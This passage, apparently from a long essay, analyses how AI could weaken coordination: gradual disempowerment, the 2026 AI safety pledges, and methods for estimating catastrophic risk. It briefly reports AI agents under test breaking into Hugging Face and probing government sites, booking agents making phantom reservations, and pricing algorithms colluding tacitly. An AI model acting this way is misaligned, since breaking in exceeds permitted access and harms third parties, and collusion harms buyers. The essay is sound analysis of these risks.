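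Kulveit replied that the people nominally in charge often have less control than it seems. He expects an AI system in a government ministry to serve the institution rather than the minister. He points out that Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, although the King now has little say over it. Owning shares would not be enough either, because property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. One of his co-authors added that leaders might see the danger and still accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth in return for leaving everything to AI afterwards. They might also fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, as players did in some of the threshold experiments.

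The example of the monarchy supports Davidson's argument at least as well as Kulveit's. English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious at the time, and they lost it to other people who wanted it. The example does show that a ruler can keep the title after losing the power.

Davidson is probably right that people would notice, but noticing helps only if they can still act. In the earlier model of spirals, a slow decline was easy to stop as long as something kept repairing the damage. Here people would repair it by voting, striking and taxing, which are the powers they would be losing. They would have to act while the economy still needed them, when the problem might not yet look urgent.

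Even if a few dozen leaders reached his deal, they might protect their own positions and leave everyone else without influence. That would not disempower all of humanity, but it would be nearly the same for most people, and it could become the lasting tyranny that Caplan feared.

### Whether aligned AI would restore coordination

The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano had a similar disagreement in 2021. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch imagined companies handing their management over to AI one after another, because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies come to trade mainly with one another, and eventually they use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. Stopping one company would achieve little, since another would take its place. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one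 that continues regardless of who takes part.

Christiano agreed that the ability to coordinate matters in almost any account of an existential catastrophe. But he thought that AI systems aligned with their owners could compete hard and still protect them, because keeping people alive and in control would take very few resources. He therefore thought that this path to catastrophe depends on a failure of alignment. Critch agreed that the resources needed would be tiny in the long run, but thought that early in the race, groups that ignored human values could still gain enough of an advantage to push out the others.

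Whether a group can keep people in charge of AI and still compete depends largely on whether doing so costs it something once or every year. Suppose two equally rich groups compete and only one insists on human control. If this costs it a tenth of its wealth once, it still has 47% of their combined wealth. If it loses 5% relative to its rival every year, it has only 7% after 50 years. Having a manager approve every decision is a continuing cost, while having a trustworthy system report once a year costs almost nothing. Nobody yet knows how much supervision advanced systems will need.

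Obedient systems can also produce results that nobody wants. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine booking systems that make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty, although every system worked as intended. The paper also cites simulations in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating. Those algorithms cooperated, but sellers gained at buyers' expense.

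Loyal AI advisers would therefore help in a stag hunt, where two governments' advisers could quickly work out that both sides were willing to cooperate, and might find ways to prove it without revealing secrets. They would not help in the outbreak-reporting dilemma described earlier, because a loyal adviser would tell each government to conceal its outbreak, and only penalties or payments would change that advice. AI could help governments draft and monitor an agreement that included such penalties or payments, just as it can help citizens find common ground, but the governments would still have to agree to be bound by it.

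### Promises and pauses in 2026

In 2026 several companies and governments tried to restrain the race, or at least said they wanted to. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began the year by dropping its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in a new version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the payoff example, a developer that is careful alone gives up most of its chance of winning, which suggests why Anthropic made the change. The episode also shows that rivals have little reason to trust a company's promise if the company can rewrite it.

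In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate internationally. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, though voicing support does not bind their companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

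More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already ahead.

Embedded evaluators are the most useful of these ideas, because they could reduce the secrecy that makes restraint unstable in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But that depends on how much they see and whether they can tell anyone outside the company, since rivals learn nothing if the evaluators report only to their host.

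On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Its next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not slow development on either side.

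Four days later Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding". Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model the audits could reduce risk by making companies take more care, but the race would continue because each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

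| Step | Who committed to what | How others can check | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new policy | Anthropic will publish safety roadmaps and risk reports, without the old promise to pause | Mostly by reading what the company publishes | Its own policy, which it can change |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody; the signatories asked the American government to act | Nothing to check | Nothing |
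| Amodei's essay and the embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI will admit outside evaluators | Through the evaluators, if they can report freely | The companies' word |
| US–China dialogue | Both governments will hold talks | By whether the talks take place | No limits on AI to enforce |
| White House accord | Six companies will adopt safety controls and accept audits | Through outside auditors | No legal force and no penalties |

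The most concrete restraint came from one company, OpenAI, after incidents involving its own systems. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after more incidents, it paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

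These pauses count against Dasdan's prediction that voluntary pauses will not happen or will quickly collapse, but they do not refute it. He says he would be wrong if major developers took part in a verified pause of at least 12 months. OpenAI stopped alone, and none of its pauses had lasted that long by the end of 2026. It also had its own reason to stop, because an agent that breaks into other organisations exposes the company to lawsuits and investigations. In the payoff example, this means L had become large for OpenAI itself. A company has much less reason to pause over a danger that would fall mostly on other people.

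Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that norms for AI would need a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor those lines and political means to punish violations. The commitments of 2026 made some progress on monitoring. None of them limited how fast anyone may develop AI, so evaluators and auditors have no such limit to check. One option is to limit the computing power that companies use for training, since large clusters of specialised chips are easier to find than software. Dasdan warns that such a limit would weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips. Governments would have to lower it regularly, as members of the Montreal Protocol did with their limits on CFCs.

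## How these pathways are evaluated, and the objections

AI has not yet caused a global catastrophe by weakening people's ability to act together, so researchers cannot estimate the chance of one by counting past cases. Instead, they ask experts for probabilities, model the causal steps that could lead to harm, or write scenarios.

### Asking experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and read one another's anonymous reasons in between. It surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each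 level was by 2030.

On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carried on as before. Two of the 18 are closely related to coordination failure: competition between AI developers or states, at 16.6%, and inadequate regulation and oversight, at about 14%. More than a fifth of the experts also put the loss of a shared reality among their three greatest concerns.

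These figures depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. An outcome counted if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), an academic review, cites two stricter thresholds. Bostrom and Ćirković proposed ten million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and the Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of a tenth of humanity. Whether Hurricane Katrina and COVID-19 count as catastrophes depends on which threshold is used.

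| Threshold | Hurricane Katrina (under 2,000 deaths, about $125 billion) | COVID-19 (about 17 million deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | No | Catastrophe |
| A tenth of humanity | No | No |

A 10% estimate of catastrophe in the study could therefore mean a 10% chance that AI does as much financial damage as one very bad hurricane. Nobody can tell which kind of harm each expert had in mind. According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

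The choice of experts probably matters too. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while people with a record of accurate forecasts put it at 0.38%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be more worried than average and that their figures measure belief, not observed frequency.

The study's definition also treats a "global breakdown of truth and trust" as a catastrophe in itself, while in Ord's terms it would be only a risk factor. So two people who agree about what will happen could still give very different answers to the survey.

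### A list of threats with no entry for coordination

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which is separate from the journal's commission on COVID-19, published its findings in October 2026. It measured threats in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, it estimated the difference in DALYs between a plausible best future and a plausible worst one from 2025 to 2100, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health*.

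Business Today reports that a threat made the list only if it accounted for at least a billion DALYs by 2100, there was enough data to model it, and policy could make a real difference. If the average death removes 40 years of healthy life, a billion DALYs is about 25 million deaths, or roughly 330,000 a year. Smoking and high blood pressure easily qualify.

Of the 17 threats the Commission identified, it thought two, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, could cause human extinction. It estimated that reducing the risk of malicious AI use could save 10.4 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), about the same as its estimate for obesity. But the evidence behind the two estimates is very different. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* says that forecasters disagreed widely about AI, and that the estimates for it are theoretical because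 no global-scale malicious AI event has happened.

The reported list has no entry for coordination failure. The Commission considered more than diseases and weapons, since the list includes income inequality, low educational attainment and declining aid for health. The omission is more likely due to the need for data than to a narrow scope. Governments publish their aid budgets every year, but nobody keeps a comparable record of how well states act together.

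The Commission treated coordination as part of the solution. Common Dreams quotes its call for "collective action between nations and within nations". Rockström, Denton and colleagues (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, cover five dangers, from climate change to asteroids, and also say that all of them require better global governance. So leaving coordination failure off a list of threats is weak evidence that it is unimportant. But the omission leaves people who worry about coordination failure without a figure to compare with those for other threats.

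A different commission might have chosen differently. In June 2026 *The Lancet* published another commission's work on misinformation. According to an excerpt in HIFA's *The Lancet Commission on rethinking misinformation, health, and human security* (2026), the UN and the World Economic Forum had ranked misinformation above extreme weather and armed conflict as a short-term threat. Those rankings come from opinion surveys, which do not require anyone to model the harm.

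### Modelling the causal steps

Engineers estimate how likely a nuclear plant is to fail by drawing a tree of the things that could go wrong, assigning a probability to each and combining them. This is called probabilistic risk assessment. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a version that traces paths from an AI system's abilities to harm in society. Assessors place each risk in a broad band, such as between one power of ten and the next, and write down their assumptions. A critic can then dispute a particular step instead of the whole conclusion.

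The method works best when the parts of a system are well understood. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can divide a power grid into its parts and look up how often each transformer fails, but they cannot do the same with a modern AI system, which may also fail in ways nobody has anticipated. Trust between governments is at least as hard to divide into parts.

People are also bad at noticing missing branches. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and two colleagues showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When the researchers left out several major causes, people should have put about six times as much probability on "all other problems", but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics did little better. An AI risk model with no branch for coordination failure could mislead experts in the same way.

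The nuclear industry has used these methods long enough for researchers to compare predictions with actual accidents, as Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018) did in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*. At the pessimistic end, analysts expected each reactor to suffer core damage once in 10,000 years of operation. The world's reactors had run for a combined 10,000 to 15,000 years, so at that rate there should have been about one such accident. There had been three (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), or five if each damaged reactor at Fukushima counts separately. Analysts would also have expected about 0.1 large releases of radioactivity, and there were at least two.

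Those counts are weaker evidence against the predictions than they seem. When one accident is expected, three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The predictions were also for light-water reactors, and Chernobyl was a different type. Excluding Chernobyl, Fukushima is the only large release if it counts as one accident, and the predicted chance of at least one was about 10%.

Because a handful of accidents proves little, Sornette and colleagues used a database of 99 nuclear incidents between 1952 and 2009. Losses of more than $1 billion occurred about 100 times as often as well-known safety studies had predicted. The comparison is rough because those studies dated largely from the 1970s and the database covered many kinds of nuclear facility, but a hundredfold gap is hard to explain by these differences alone.

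Sornette and colleagues explain the pattern in the incident data as the result of cascading failures. Suppose each failure has an even chance of setting off another, and each additional failure multiplies the loss by 2.7. A loss ten times as large is then only about five times as rare, which matches the data. Safety improvements after Chernobyl cut the number of incidents by about 70%, but the researchers found no significant change in the chance that an incident would become very costly, which suggests that operators had not become better at containing incidents.

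The nuclear analyses usually considered one reactor at a time and assumed a good safety culture and little interaction with the surroundings. An analyst who assumes that governments will cooperate in a pandemic makes a similar mistake. The nuclear record shows that such assumptions can lead analysts to miss much of the risk, but the factor of 100 is specific to nuclear power.

### Scenarios and exercises

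Scenarios such as Kasirzadeh's collapse in 2040 or the Demos bank run can include feedback, rivalry and panic, which are hard to represent in a tree. However, such scenarios do not give a probability.

Exercises in which officials act out their roles provide better evidence. In 2019 the American government ran one called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a new influenza virus arriving from China and killing 586,000 Americans. Officials were unsure which agency was in charge, and states struggled to get supplies. Similar problems appeared a few months later, when COVID-19 arrived. An exercise can test whether the people who would have to coordinate are able to, but it cannot show how likely a pandemic is.

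The three methods are most useful together. An exercise can reveal a weak step, a causal model can show which dangers depend on it, and experts can then estimate how likely that step is to fail. That is a much narrower question than how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and people can check the answer sooner.

### Undercounting and double counting

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp shared Liu, Lauta and Maas's objection to studying one hazard at a time. They argued that the field neglected vulnerability, exposure and how people respond.

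Whether this leads to an undercount depends on what the estimate covers. Ord's figure of one in 30 for engineered pandemics is meant to describe the world as it is, so it already includes pandemics that become existential catastrophes because states fail to cooperate. The estimate would be too low only if Ord had assumed a better response than governments would really give. A list of hazards may therefore obscure the role of coordination without underestimating the total risk, and adding coordination failure to the list separately would count some catastrophes twice.

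Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 10%, and most of it comes from engineered pandemics. The invented figures below are in percentage points.

| | Happens only if coordination fails | Happens anyway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Everything else | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Removing the threat of engineered pandemics would eliminate 8 of the 10 points, and repairing coordination would eliminate 6. Doing both would eliminate 9 rather than 14, because 5 of the points come from pandemics that either remedy would prevent.

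The value of each remedy depends on whether the other is already in place. Repairing coordination saves only 1 more point once engineered pandemics are impossible, while removing the pandemic threat saves another 3 if coordination has been repaired first. An organisation that funds work on coordination should therefore ask what others are already doing about the main hazards, and not claim the full 6 points as its own.

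Double counting is a problem for the expert survey as well. Suppose competition leads a company to release an unsafe model that helps someone make a biological weapon. That event could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one of the 24 risks would prove catastrophic, and they warn readers not to infer it. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of proving catastrophic, the chance that at least one would do so is 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same event.

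Adding together the Lancet Commission's figures would also count some harm twice. Its co-chair Christopher Murray calls all 17 threats interconnected, according to NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act*. A cut in health aid, for instance, does much of its damage by increasing child deaths from malnutrition, which is also on the list.

### Can coordination failure explain any disaster?

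After almost any disaster, somebody can name people who should have worked together better. In December 2004 a tsunami killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean, which had no warning system like the one in the Pacific. This looks like a coordination failure, because governments could have built a system together, but it also looks like a lack of money or a reasonable decision to spend it on more common dangers. People also tend to think an event was more predictable than it was once they know how it ended, as Fischhoff showed in 1975.

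The theory can't be disproved if every poor response is taken as proof that coordination failed and every good one as proof that it worked. Proponents can reply that some failures count against it, such as the malaria campaign, which was well coordinated but lacked adequate tools. A response that succeeds even though states refuse to cooperate would also count against it.

The tsunami's first waves reached Aceh in Indonesia, where most of the victims lived, in roughly 20 minutes, so even a good international system would have had little time to warn them. The waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka, where more than 30,000 people died. A warning could have saved many of them if somebody on the coast had been ready to pass it on. The lack of a shared warning system is therefore a good explanation for many deaths in Sri Lanka but a poor one for most deaths in Aceh. The objection defeats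 a vague claim about coordination, but not one that specifies who could have acted and when.

### Do long causal stories seem more likely than they are?

Even experts can find a detailed scenario too believable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, although a break in relations after an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

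The probabilities of the steps multiply, as they do for the argument's four premises. A story with seven steps, each 70% likely given the ones before, has only about an 8% chance of happening in full.

But splitting a story into steps can also make it look too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who survives the early stages has probably shown strengths that will help him in the later ones, so those chances should have been higher. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. It could affect estimates of coordination failure too, because one failure makes the next more likely, as with the three layers of defence.

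Many routes may also lead to the same outcome. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a nearly 10% chance that at least one occurs. The general claim that weaker coordination will contribute to some catastrophe can therefore be fairly likely even though every detailed scenario is very unlikely. Writers who use a vivid scenario to support the general claim still have to show that other routes exist and are not the same route with different details.

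### Would people recover?

A catastrophe could kill most people without ending humanity. If one killed 99% of the world's population, about 80 million people would survive, many times the number alive when farming began. In his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that prominent estimates of existential risk often rest on thin evidence. For coordination failure, the evidence is especially thin for the last stage, from mass death to extinction. Poor cooperation between governments can plausibly make a pandemic much deadlier, but it does not make the virus more likely to reach people on a remote island.

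Proponents can answer that survivors might be unable to rebuild without easily reached coal and oil, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely that is. Their better answer is that preventing hundreds of millions of deaths is reason enough to improve coordination, even if the catastrophe would not be existential. This argument concerns global catastrophic risk, so people who rely on it should not also claim that the whole future of humanity is at stake.

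Thorstad has another argument, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), that applies even if extinction is a serious possibility. Suppose the chance of extinction is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives has a value of v. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

If r, the risk per century, is one in six, the future is worth five centuries on average. Halving the risk in this century alone raises that to only five and a half, because the risk returns to one in six in the next century. Halving the risk in every century raises the average to 11 centuries.

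The case for improving coordination is weaker if the improvement lasts only a few decades, as arms-control treaties often have, and stronger if it creates institutions that reduce many kinds of risk for centuries, since removing one hazard leaves the others in place. But very few institutions have lasted that long, and one that nobody could remove might become the permanent tyranny that Caplan feared.

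### Are broad remedies too hard?

Even if poor coordination contributes to a large share of the risk, it may be harder to fix than a single hazard is to remove. In the invented example, engineered pandemics account for 8 points and coordination for 6. Spending on coordination therefore does more good only if it fixes a share of the coordination problem more than a third larger than the share of the pandemic threat that the same money could remove. There is also no equivalent of a vaccine trial for testing a programme to build trust between rival powers.

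The experts in the Delphi study also considered a scenario in which governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from almost 17% to 7%, a bigger proportional drop than for dangerous capabilities or weapons, which both went from about 21% to 12%. But the scenario assumes that governments and companies make the effort, and the coordination problem is whether they will do so while they compete. The drop therefore shows how much the experts think cooperation would help, but gives little indication of how to achieve it or whether that would be easy. Saeri and colleagues also say that they did not ask which remedies would work.

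The best reply is that a remedy for poor coordination can target one particular problem. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, had already set up a fund to pay for doses at the start of an emergency. In September 2024, about five weeks after WHO declared an emergency over mpox, Gavi used it to order 500,000 doses for African countries. The fund required governments to pay in advance, but not to trust one another more. Deposit insurance and the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol also solved particular problems without changing people's character.

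Unlike targeted improvements, general ones can help against dangers nobody has foreseen. Governments can agree now on how to share a vaccine for a pathogen that does not exist yet, even though no company can stockpile one. The objection is therefore strong against proposals to improve trust or cooperation in general, but much weaker against a specific agreement that would help in many emergencies.

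### What a testable claim would specify

Most of these objections are weaker when a claim about coordination is specific enough to be proved wrong. The claim should state the hazard, the joint action it requires, the missing input, the time available and an indicator fixed in advance. The sharing of COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 is a good test case because COVAX, the international programme for sharing them, had set a public target before any vaccine was approved.

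| Part of the claim | COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Deaths from COVID-19 in low-income countries |
| Joint action required | States that make or buy vaccines share enough for every country to protect a fifth of its people |
| Missing input | Binding promises to share |
| Time available | From the first approvals in December 2020 to the end of 2021 |
| Indicator | COVAX delivers two billion doses by the end of 2021 |

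COVAX delivered fewer than one billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines would have prevented about 45% more deaths in low-income countries if every one of those countries had vaccinated a fifth of its people by then.

The target might have been missed because the world had too few doses or because poor countries could not use them, rather than because of a lack of promises. Health workers around the world gave about nine billion doses in 2021, so by the end of the year there was enough vaccine to meet the target. But doses were scarce in the spring, and India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, restricted exports during an enormous wave of infections. Some countries also had trouble using the doses they received. Nigeria destroyed about a million expired doses in December 2021, though many donated doses had arrived with only weeks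 left to use them. The claim that promises were lacking therefore holds up well for the second half of the year and less well for the first.

The explanation for COVAX's shortfall is still partly a judgement in hindsight. COVAX set its target in advance, but nobody had to say beforehand what would explain a failure to meet it. For the next pandemic, someone could write down both the expected shortfall and its causes. They could predict that in the six months after regulators approve a vaccine, low-income countries will receive less than half their share by population, and that export limits and earlier purchases by rich countries will account for most of the gap. The prediction would be wrong if the doses arrived on time, or if they arrived but went unused because clinics lacked staff.

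AI played no obvious part in the shortfall of 2021, so anyone who expects it to make the next response worse has to name a different missing input. One candidate is older people's willingness to accept a vaccine when a clinic offers it. The indicator could be the share who accept within three months. Anyone making the prediction would have to state how much lower that share will be among people who saw AI-generated falsehoods about the vaccine than among similar people who did not.
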